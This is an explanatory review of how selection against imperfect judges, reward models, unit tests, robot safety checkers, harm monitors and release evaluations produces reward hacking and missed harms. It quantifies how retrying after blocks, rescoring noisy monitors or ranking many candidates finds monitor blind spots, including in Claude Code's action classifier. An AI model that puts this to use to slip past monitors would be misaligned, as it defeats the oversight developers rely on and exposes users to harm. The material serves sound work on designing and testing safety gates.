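Developers also use language models as judges, and often check a judge by measuring how well its scores correlate with trusted ratings over a large set of answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that a high correlation can be misleading. Some prompts get good answers from nearly every model and others get bad ones. A judge can get a high correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt.

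The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt and GPT-5 as the judge. The judge's scores correlated with the reference ratings at 0.47 across all answers, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg measures a judge's practical value by its recovery, the improvement over random choice as a share of the improvement from perfect choice. Recovery was 21.0 percent. The judge picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random guessing.

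Landesberg then tried five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The last two columns are similar, as the normal model predicts. If true values have standard deviation t and a correlation of r with the scores, best-of-n improves true quality by r × t × (the expected maximum of n standard normal draws). Perfect choice would improve it by t × (the same expected maximum). So recovery should equal r, the within-prompt correlation, for any n. All five judges come within six percentage points of this, which suggests that a developer could use the within-prompt correlation as a rough estimate of recovery.

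Including obviously bad answers in an evaluation makes a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent, although it was no better at telling the other four apart.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two-thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied. Asking it which of two answers was better, instead of scoring each separately, raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent in a test with two answers per prompt. But direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in smaller tests where the judge compared every pair among four answers. Recovery fell from 26.2 to 12.3 percent with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8 to 68.6 percent with GPT-5 on 40 prompts.

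Correcting the scores for optimism doesn't improve the judge's choices if the correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Landesberg applied such a correction to all five judges. It raised overall correlation by about 23 percent on average but hardly changed recovery.

The four answers in the main test came from two models with different instructions, whereas best-of-n normally draws all its answers from a single model. In a pilot that used a single model, overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was just 2.2 percent. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so that recovery figure is very imprecise, but it suggests that the main test wasn't unusually hard.

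### Penalising uncertain scores

When some scores are noisier than others, it makes sense to lower the noisier ones more. Researchers call this pessimism.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data from different random starting points in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They combined the five scores in three ways, using the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, but with a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, true quality still fell at large n when answers were selected by the average score. It did not fall with the other two methods up to n = 12,500. One reward model that greatly overrates an answer can raise the average but not the lowest score.

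This works only when the five models make different mistakes. Since they share their training data and the pretrained model they started from, they may all overrate the same answer, and then even the lowest score is too high.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates the uncertainty with a single extra network, trained to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. In the main test, a small Llama model answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Accuracy with ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers per problem. With the penalty, it was 81.1 percent at 512 answers.

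The results on two other benchmarks are harder to interpret. With 512 answers, accuracy on the reasoning test BigBench-Hard was 1.7 percent with the reward model alone, 11.0 percent with the reward model and penalty combined, and 22.1 percent with the penalty alone, which means picking the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the figures were 8.5, 10.1 and 11.9 percent. Using the reward model's score therefore lowered accuracy on both tests, and the penalty helped partly by counteracting that effect. These results show that pessimism can protect against a bad reward model, but not that it can get much more out of a good one.

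### Win rate and average quality

Best-of-n may be better than these failures suggest, depending on what the developer wants. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges it by its win rate, or how often the chosen answer is truly better than one drawn straight from the chatbot, with ties counting as half. The paper measures the reward model's error, ε, by how often it ranks two typical answers wrongly.

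They then ask how far best-of-n can fall short of a better chatbot that the developer wants to match. Their upper limit on the shortfall has two parts. One grows roughly in proportion to n × ε, because selecting harder gives the reward model's mistakes more influence. The other shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain answers as good as the better chatbot's. With the right n, the total is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee possible for any method that draws answers and scores them with that reward model.

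Earlier work by Audrey Huang and colleagues concluded instead that best-of-n is not optimal, because a more complicated method can achieve higher average true quality. The two results are compatible because a win rate, unlike average quality, counts a disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one equally, as one loss each. That may be reasonable for everyday chat, but average quality seems the better measure for a safety gate, since a rare answer could do great harm without noticeably affecting the win rate.

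For example, suppose one answer in 10,000 has a serious flaw that happens to earn it a top score. Best-of-16 picks a flawed answer 0.16 percent of the time, best-of-1,000 picks one 9.5 percent of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63 percent of the time.

Sriraman and Block's proposed remedy is to draw N answers, keep the top 1/M by score and choose one of those at random. With M = 16, the chance of a flawed answer in this example stays at about 0.16 percent even with 10,000 draws. This turns best-of-n back into a gate with a fixed threshold, because drawing more answers locates the cutoff for the top sixteenth more precisely without raising it. The developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual method where users can simply tune n.

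### Resampling until the tests pass

A developer can keep generating programs until one passes a set of unit tests, which check that a program gives the right output for particular inputs. The threshold is fixed, and extra attempts only make it more likely that some program will pass. But a wrong program can also pass if the tests miss its mistake, and rerunning the same tests won't reveal the mistake.

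Suppose each attempt at a task has probability p of being correct and probability q of being wrong but passing anyway. The first attempt to pass is correct with probability p/(p + q), however many attempts it took. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that more computing power cannot raise accuracy above this limit.

The researchers measured the ceiling on two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each model generated programs until one passed the original unit tests, and the researchers then checked the passing programs against much more thorough tests. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the original tests. Several produced so many that even with unlimited attempts they couldn't match GPT-4o's single attempt. These models are old and the tasks are easy by current standards, but the ceiling exists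 for any model whose wrong programs sometimes pass.

More attempts can also lower the quality of the programs that pass, even though each attempt is independent of the last, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.60 and q = 0.01, and half are hard, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.04, then after one attempt each, most of the passing programs are for easy tasks, and about 8 percent of all passing programs are wrong. After unlimited attempts, every task has a passing program, and about 41 percent of these programs are wrong, because four-fifths of those for hard tasks are wrong.

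If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer in this example should stop after two attempts. Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real results from four models in the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, with up to 200 attempts per task. At the same four-to-one ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though they treated computing as free. When a wrong program did enough harm, the best number was zero. When it did little harm, the best number was much higher for some models, and the researchers couldn't explain why the models differed so much.

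The wrong programs that passed the original tests often failed on inputs those tests had left out. One task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. A program that also converted decimals to whole numbers passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. Better tests lower q and so raise the ceiling. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a developer using one can keep resampling without this risk.

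## Choosing robot actions with an imperfect safety check

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Many policies propose a slightly different movement each time they run, so a developer can also apply best-of-n to robots, using a separate checker to score the proposed movements.

Choosing among many candidate actions could greatly reduce a robot's error. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) drew 10,000 candidate actions for each of 1,000 recorded situations and picked the one closest to what an expert had done. This cut the error by 59.3 percent for a policy called OpenVLA. But they already knew the expert's action, whereas a robot at work has to rely on a checker that makes mistakes.

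In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how those mistakes affect safety. They added the errors to the checker in simulation, so they could rescore the chosen actions without them.

### The 60 cases and the three errors

The tasks come from a benchmark in *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) that tests whether robot arms can handle household objects safely. Khattar and colleagues used four groups of tasks: grasping objects properly, working with a simulated person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and avoiding a hand that is holding something. Each group has five instructions, each at three levels of difficulty (L0 to L2), for a total of 60 cases. A violation means the robot touches something it must not or grips something too hard.

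At each decision, the policy π0.5 proposes 1 to 75 candidate actions, and a simulator predicts the first five control steps of each. The checker gives equal weight to safety and progress. The safety score is zero with no predicted violations and falls towards −1 as they add up. The progress score rises when the gripper approaches, grasps or lifts the right object, or moves it towards its goal. The robot carries out five steps of the highest-scoring action and then chooses again, up to 40 times per episode. The researchers ran ten episodes per case for each number of candidates and each kind of error.

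One version of the checker added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. This noise is large, because moving a held object 10 centimetres closer to its goal earns full marks for that part of the progress score. In the other two versions, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. These errors are systematic and affect some actions more than others.

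Only the checker has errors. After it chooses an action, an accurate simulator scores that action from the same starting state, by the same rule. The difference between the two scores is the overstatement. The researchers also recorded how often the robot finished the whole task without a violation, which they call safe completion. For comparison, they ran a perfect checker, which chooses by the accurate score.

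### A small benefit on average

Across all 60 cases and all three kinds of error, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent with a perfect checker. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3 to 9.1 percent, compared with 4.5 percent with a perfect checker. The faulty checkers therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

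| Checker (75 candidates) | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation | Checker's score for chosen actions | Accurate score for the same actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 0.190 | 0.020 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% | 0.031 | 0.026 |

Each row is based on 600 episodes, so differences of two or three points in safe completion could be due to chance. The gap in violations between the perfect checker and the faulty ones is much clearer.

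With noisy positions, almost nine-tenths of the average score was overstatement, and choosing among 75 actions was hardly better than taking the first one. When the simulated arm was too strong, the overstatement was far smaller, but violations were almost as common as with noisy positions. A few dangerous actions barely change an average score, so a small average overstatement is poor evidence that a safety check works.

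Even with a perfect checker, safe completion had already reached about 50 percent with five candidates. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) reported gains from this kind of selection using five candidates. Going from 5 candidates to 75 can therefore do little to raise safe completion, and it gives the checker's errors many more chances to affect which action is chosen.

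### Where more candidates did harm

In some groups of tasks, results got worse as the robot considered more actions.

| Tasks and error | Candidates | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with a person, L2, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Avoiding obstacles, L0, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
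| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
| Placing a frying pan, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, to show the effect, so the winner's curse applies to the table itself. Each figure in the single-task rows comes from ten episodes. If the number of candidates made no difference, a drop like the one for the soda can, from five successes in ten to one in ten, would happen about 7 percent of the time. With 60 cases and three kinds of error to choose from, a few such drops should occur by chance.

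The first row has better support. The researchers repeated the comparison with 18 runs per case. Safe completion fell from 77 to 64 percent, and violations rose from 13 to 20 percent. If the 18 runs include the original ten, as seems likely, safe completion in the new runs alone fell from 70 to about 58 percent. The pattern for avoiding obstacles was weaker in the larger sample.

The mechanism is clearest in the frying pan task. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the checker's average score for the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their accurate score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task, although with a perfect checker it completed it safely 100 percent of the time. In the banana task, the robot placed the banana in every episode, but it broke a safety rule more often when it had more candidates.

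### Unsafe actions the checker accepts and unsafe actions it misses

The robot can end up with an unsafe action in two ways. One is an accepted unsafe choice, in which the checker predicts the violation but the action makes so much progress that it still scores highest. In the paper's formula, a violation in one of the five steps lowers the total score by 0.1, while grasping the right object raises it by 0.2. This can happen even with a perfect checker, because the problem is how the score weighs safety against progress.

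A missed unsafe choice is a false acceptance caused by the checker's error. The checker predicts no violation, but the accurate simulator shows one.

A developer can prevent accepted unsafe choices by discarding every action with a predicted violation and then choosing the remaining action with the most progress. Khattar and colleagues call this safety-first selection. It can't prevent missed unsafe choices, because a missed unsafe action has a safety score of zero, the best possible, and so isn't discarded. If that action had the highest total score before, it also has the most progress among the actions with a safety score of zero, so it is still chosen.

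The researchers tried safety-first selection on saved decisions from the 40 cases at L0 and L1, using the checker with noisy positions. For each decision, they applied the rule to the first 5 saved candidates, then the first 10, and so on up to all 75. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. This is about 1 percent of the decisions, but a robot may make 40 decisions in one episode. With the two faulty-arm checkers and the ordinary scoring rule, missed unsafe choices also rose as the number of candidates grew, from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong.

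More candidates don't automatically lead to more misses. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the actions that look safe is unsafe. If the unsafe actions make no more progress than the others, the robot picks an unsafe one 1 percent of the time, whether it has 5 candidates or 75. But if an unsafe action always looks like the quickest way to the goal, such as a path straight through an obstacle, the robot picks one 5 percent of the time with 5 candidates and 53 percent of the time with 75. The observed increase was much smaller, which suggests a weaker link between apparent progress and hidden danger.

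Part of the increase may instead come from decisions that were left out of the count with 5 candidates. In 268 decisions, all 5 actions had a predicted violation, so safety-first selection chose nothing and the researchers excluded them. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one action with no predicted violation. Situations in which the first five actions all look unsafe are probably dangerous, so an action that finally passes may well be a miss. The paper doesn't report how many of the 66 extra misses came from these decisions. Such misses would still matter for safety, because a robot that would have stopped with 5 candidates goes ahead with 75, much like a developer who resamples a program until it passes the tests.

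Khattar and colleagues conclude that no rule based on the checker's own predictions can filter out the missed actions. This holds for rules that use only the safety and progress scores, but it seems too strong in general, because a rule that also required a minimum predicted distance from obstacles might catch some of them.

Other researchers use information beyond the checker's verdict. This extra information is especially important for learned safety filters, which assess a compressed representation of the scene. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same representation, in which case the filter treats them identically. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, also measure the underlying model's uncertainty and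 steer the robot away from situations unlike those in the model's training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that becomes more cautious when the model's recent predictions were wrong.

### Softer selection and different weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. The first was soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random but favours higher scores. It helped most when the simulated arm was wrong. At the best settings, safe completion rose from 48.7 to 53.0 percent with the weak arm and from 47.8 to 52.2 percent with the strong one, and violations fell by more than two points in both. With noisy positions, safe completion rose only from 44.5 to 45.8 percent, and violations fell from 9.8 to 8.2 percent.

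The best setting was different for each kind of error, and a developer wouldn't normally know which kind a checker makes. The researchers picked the best of four settings on the same 60 cases they used to report the results, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated. Two of the results are higher than the perfect checker's 49.8 percent, which may be due to chance or may be because even the perfect checker looks only five steps ahead.

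The second remedy was to change the weights on safety and progress. The researchers followed a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) to search for the weights that gave the chosen actions the highest accurate scores on saved decisions. They then combined the new weights with soft selection.

The new weights worked well in the L2 tasks with a person and an arm that was too strong. With 75 candidates, the robot completed 43 of 50 episodes safely, compared with 34 for soft selection with the original weights, and episodes with a violation fell from 6 to 2. The gain was much smaller across the 57 cases not used to fit the weights, where safe completion rose from 52.3 to 53.9 percent and violations fell from 5.4 to 4.4 percent. With an arm that was too weak, the new weights reduced safe completion from 54.2 to 48.8 percent and increased violations from 3.2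 to 5.1 percent. The researchers had fitted the weights for these two errors on only three cases.

With noisy positions, the best-fitting weight on safety was zero, which in effect switched off the safety check. This was presumably because the noise made the check's predictions so uninformative that ignoring them raised the average score. Safe completion rose from 45.5 to 47.7 percent, but violations also rose, from 8.5 to 9.2 percent, even though the researchers fitted and tested these weights on the same cases. A developer who tunes a safety gate to maximise an average that mixes safety with usefulness could get the same result without noticing.

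### Learned checkers and real robots

The experiment used one policy, artificial errors and ten runs per case, all in simulation. Real checkers are often learned models, whose errors may differ in size from these and are harder to describe. Fitting the weights also requires accurate scores for the saved actions, which a developer working with a real robot may not have.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a similar effect with learned checkers, also in simulation. They trained a checker on 500 pairs of actions, each labelled with the better one. When a robot arm used it to choose among 16 slightly varied actions for opening a drawer, the arm got a true task score of 530, compared with 755 when it took one such action at random. With 2,000 labelled pairs, choosing with the checker beat taking a single random action for every number of candidates tested.

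Ordinary accuracy tests may not show which kind of checker a developer has. In a related test, Bakshi and Bose used a learned scorer to search for good action sequences. The scorer picked the better of two recorded examples 88 percent of the time, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true quality among the sequences the robot was choosing from. Landesberg found the same problem with chatbot judges.

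*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 robot checkers, reports that researchers have hardly studied how far a robot can optimise against a learned checker before the checker's scores stop tracking the task. The survey treats ranking as a fairly forgiving use, for which good average accuracy is enough, because the candidates are not designed to fool the checker. It sets a stricter requirement for checkers that decide whether a robot may act at all. Khattar and colleagues' results suggest that this distinction is less secure. Their policy also had no access to the checker's scores, but ranking 75 of its proposals was enough to find more of the checker's blind spots.

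There is evidence from a physical robot, though it involves training a policy on a checker's scores instead of using them to choose between actions. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to open a cabinet's middle drawer, with a learned model scoring its attempts from camera images. On a real robot arm, training raised the success rate from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed the task and opened the wrong drawer rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent.

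## Monitors that release or block outputs at a threshold

Most monitors for chatbots and software agents evaluate one output at a time, whereas a robot's checker chooses among several actions. The monitor, which is either a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity, scores each output for harm. The system releases outputs that score below a cutoff and blocks the rest. Some monitors score the user's request instead, before the model answers it.

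Developers usually set the cutoff by its false-alarm rate, because harmless examples are plentiful and harmful ones are scarce. They might run the monitor on 10,000 harmless items and put the cutoff at the score that only 100 of them reach, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That cutoff also determines the miss rate, so developers don't choose the miss rate separately.

### How much harm gets through

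Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 80 percent of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones.

| Out of 1,000,000 outputs | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 800 | 9,990 |
| Released | 200 | 989,010 |

About 1 in 5,000 released outputs is harmful, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the gate. The monitor therefore helps a great deal, even though only 7 percent of the outputs it blocks are harmful. In general, with base rate b, miss rate m and false-alarm rate f,

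harmful share of released outputs = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

The base rate can matter more than the monitor's accuracy. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks saved versions of a model during training for signs that it is becoming broadly harmful. The monitor missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous versions and flagged 2.0 percent of the safe ones. Because 217 of the 468 versions tested were dangerous, about 1 in 60 of those it passed was dangerous.

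The monitor releases only the harmful outputs that it scored as fairly harmless, so the winner's curse applies here too. If all harmful outputs are equally harmful and their scores differ only because of normally distributed noise, the 200 missed outputs score on average 1.4 standard deviations below the mean for all harmful outputs.

The scores of released outputs can't show how many of those outputs are harmful. Nearly all are harmless, so the scores would look much the same with 20 harmful outputs per million or 2,000. Someone has to check released outputs another way, and would have to read about 5,000 at random to find one harmful output. Reading those scored just below the cutoff is quicker if the monitor's misses are due to noise, but it won't find harmful outputs that the monitor consistently scores as harmless.

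### Trying again after a block

A system that blocks an output can generate another for the same request. If every request is equally likely to produce a harmful output, the harmful share of released outputs stays at about 1 in 5,000, as with resampling programs for a single task. The number of harmful outputs released rises slightly, from 200 to about 202, because with unlimited attempts all million requests end in a released output.

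But some requests are much more likely than others to produce harm. In the extreme case, all the harmful outputs come from 1,000 requests that produce one on every attempt. One attempt at each still releases 200 harmful outputs. A second attempt after each block brings the total to 360 if the monitor's errors are independent, and with unlimited attempts all 1,000 get through. Stroebl and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern when they resampled programs, with most tasks either clearly easy or clearly hard for the model.

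A system can also weaken the monitor by scoring the same output repeatedly and releasing it as soon as one score is low enough. A harmful output with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing at least one of five independent scorings. About 1 in 1,500 released outputs would then be harmful.

Rescoring changes nothing if the monitor always gives the same output the same score, but some monitors are noisy. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. Its verdict changed between runs on 17 to 25 percent of requests. Its scores were bunched so close to the maximum of 1 that the cutoff was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and tiny numerical differences decided some verdicts. Karne took a majority vote of three runs, which is a better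 use of repeated scoring. If the noise were independent between runs, the vote would cut a 20 percent miss rate to about 10 percent.

### Cutoffs that look good by luck

The winner's curse applies to a cutoff that a developer picks because it does well on a small set of examples. Suppose the developer has 20 harmful examples and sets the cutoff just low enough to catch them all. The measured miss rate is zero. But a new harmful output of the same kind has a 1 in 21 chance of scoring lower than all 20 examples, so the monitor will miss 4.8 percent of such outputs on average.

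A statistical test can guard against this, but testing each cutoff separately is not enough. Suppose the test gives any cutoff with too high an error rate at most a 5 percent chance of passing. If a developer tries 20 such cutoffs and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64 percent. Results from the same calibration sample are correlated, which lowers that chance, but it can still be well above 5 percent. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in a system that sorts documents with a cheap model and sends the uncertain ones to an expensive reference model.

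The developer can solve this by fixing the order of the tests in advance, starting with the strictest cutoff and stopping at the first failure. A bad cutoff can then be accepted only if the earliest bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The developer can therefore try any number of cutoffs without raising this risk above 5 percent. CascadeFilter has two cutoffs, so it runs a separate sequence for each value of the first and divides the 5 percent among the sequences. With 32 values of the first cutoff and 64 of the second, each test can have at most a 0.16 percent chance of accepting a bad pair. Dividing the 5 percent among all 2,048 pairs would reduce that limit to 0.0024 percent.

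This guarantee is too weak for a safety monitor. It covers agreement with the reference model, which can be wrong, and it limits only the overall error rate. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that releases everything has an overall error rate of 0.1 percent. Bounding the miss rate requires testing on harmful examples. A developer needs at least 59 of them, with no misses, to show with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent.

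Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026), in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*, also find that cutoffs based on measured error are too optimistic where there are few labelled examples. The usual remedy, a safety margin at every score, sends more documents than necessary to the expensive model, so Kim et al. add a margin only where examples are sparse. Their full method was 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier one and met its 90 percent accuracy target on 95 percent of queries.

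All of these methods assume that new items resemble the calibration set. Karne set the cutoffs of seven monitors so that each flagged 1 percent of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The same cutoffs flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of harmless prompts from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Sampling error in a set of 10,000 is only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the two collections must differ. One difference is that 46 percent of the first set was in English, compared with 79 percent of the second.

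Raising the cutoffs to correct the false-alarm rate also increases misses. Karne counted misses among 344 harmful requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another. When Karne raised the cutoffs to flag only 1 percent of the second collection, the WildGuard monitor's misses rose from 177 to 258. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent therefore depends on both the monitor and its traffic. Nghiem and colleagues likewise warn that their monitor may need recalibration when the training setup changes.

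### Harmful requests that the model answers

A monitor adds safety only when the model would otherwise do something harmful, so the monitor's miss rate matters most on requests the model would answer. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public test sets and wrote each in three wordings with the same meaning. Gemma-4-31B responded to each wording eight times, and a request counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. For 340 of the 647 requests, the table covers the wording that the model answered most often.

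| Monitor | Caught, all requests | Caught, refused requests | Caught, answered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 43% | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 45% | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 44% | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The first four monitors read only the text. The last three read the model's internal activity and caught less than a quarter of the answered requests. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because most of these monitors were good at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones overall.

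The refused requests may simply have been worse, and so easier for any monitor to recognise. Karne checked this by comparing requests within eight categories of harm, and the four text monitors together still caught more of the refused requests in every category. The gap was smaller with a second model, Qwen3-32B, and it disappeared for gpt-oss-safeguard with this wording.

Karne's measurements inside the models suggest that the model and the monitors rely on some of the same features of wording to recognise harm, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Because these errors are systematic, scoring a request again won't remove them. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on several wordings of both harmful and harmless requests, its catch rate on new requests that the model answered rose from 24 to 89 percent. It also flagged 9.4 percent of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, up from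 0.4 percent.

### Two gates in series

If a system blocks every output that either of two gates flags, a harmful output has to pass both to be released. Suppose each gate misses 20 percent of harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, 4 percent pass both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, 12 percent do. If the gates always miss the same harmful outputs, 20 percent pass, the same as with one gate.

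With a correlation of 0.5, the second gate misses 60 percent of the harmful outputs that reach it, because the first gate has already removed most of the ones that are easy to recognise. The second gate misses only 20 percent of ordinary harmful outputs, so a developer who tested it on those would greatly overestimate how much it adds.

The model's own refusals are also a gate. In Karne's study, the linear probe missed 57 percent of all harmful requests. It missed about 269 of the 340 that the model answered, compared with the 194 or so expected if the probe's errors were independent of the model's.

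Adding a second monitor helped little. Of the 344 requests, the best single monitor missed 153. The best pair missed 108 when each monitor kept its own 1 percent cutoff, but together they flagged 1.8 percent of harmless prompts. At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When pairs blocked anything either monitor flagged and could flag only 1 percent of harmless prompts in total, none beat the best single monitor.

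Karne attributes this to shared errors, but the limit on false alarms seems to matter more. To stay within the limit, both monitors need higher cutoffs, which let more harmful requests through. Monitors in 15 of the 21 possible pairs did miss the same requests more often than independent errors would predict. But the best pair under the limit missed 163 requests, and would still have missed about 149 if their errors had been independent.

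### Error rates of a deployed classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a classifier that decides whether the company's programming agent, Claude Code, may take an action such as running a command. A fast first stage, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it, and the system blocks the action only if both stages flag it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar design for chatbot conversations, in which a probe that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier.

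| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real dangerous actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes 95 percent of the false alarms, but it lets through 11 percent of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions reaching the classifier were dangerous, about 1 in 5,900 of the actions it allowed would be. Anthropic doesn't give the real base rate.

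The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The estimate is probably also too low. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the chosen design's result is partly luck. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

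After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. The system stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. This limit is important because, if the agent tried an equally dangerous action each time and the classifier's errors were independent, one would get through within three attempts 43 percent of the time.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test that compared the classifier with human reviewers. Each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), and the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). The share that testers blocked fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

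Human review would have added very little to the classifier. The testers blocked 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116.

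## Capability evaluations that clear a model for release

Before releasing a new model, a developer may test whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The developer clears the model if its measured capability is below a limit, just as a monitor accepts low scores. A model can pass because it happened to do badly on the test, so models that pass tend to be more capable than their scores indicate.

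Suppose the developer gives a model 30 independent attempts at a dangerous task and clears the model if it succeeds in less than 5 percent of them, which means at most once. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent passes 18 percent of the time, and its measured rate when it passes averages 2.6 percent. A model with a true rate of 5 percent passes 55 percent of the time, with an average measured rate of 2.0 percent when it passes. The second model succeeds half as often as the first, but their average measured rates when they pass are nearly the same.

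A low score is also harder to interpret than a high one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. A model that fails might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or another attempt. Tests therefore establish a lower bound on capability, but a developer needs an upper bound to clear a model.

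### What zero successes show

If a model fails all 30 attempts, its measured success rate is zero. The 95 percent upper bound on its true rate is the highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, the upper bound on its success rate is roughly 3/n. Zero successes in about 30 attempts is therefore compatible with a model that succeeds nearly one time in ten, and a bound of 1 percent takes about 300 attempts without a success.

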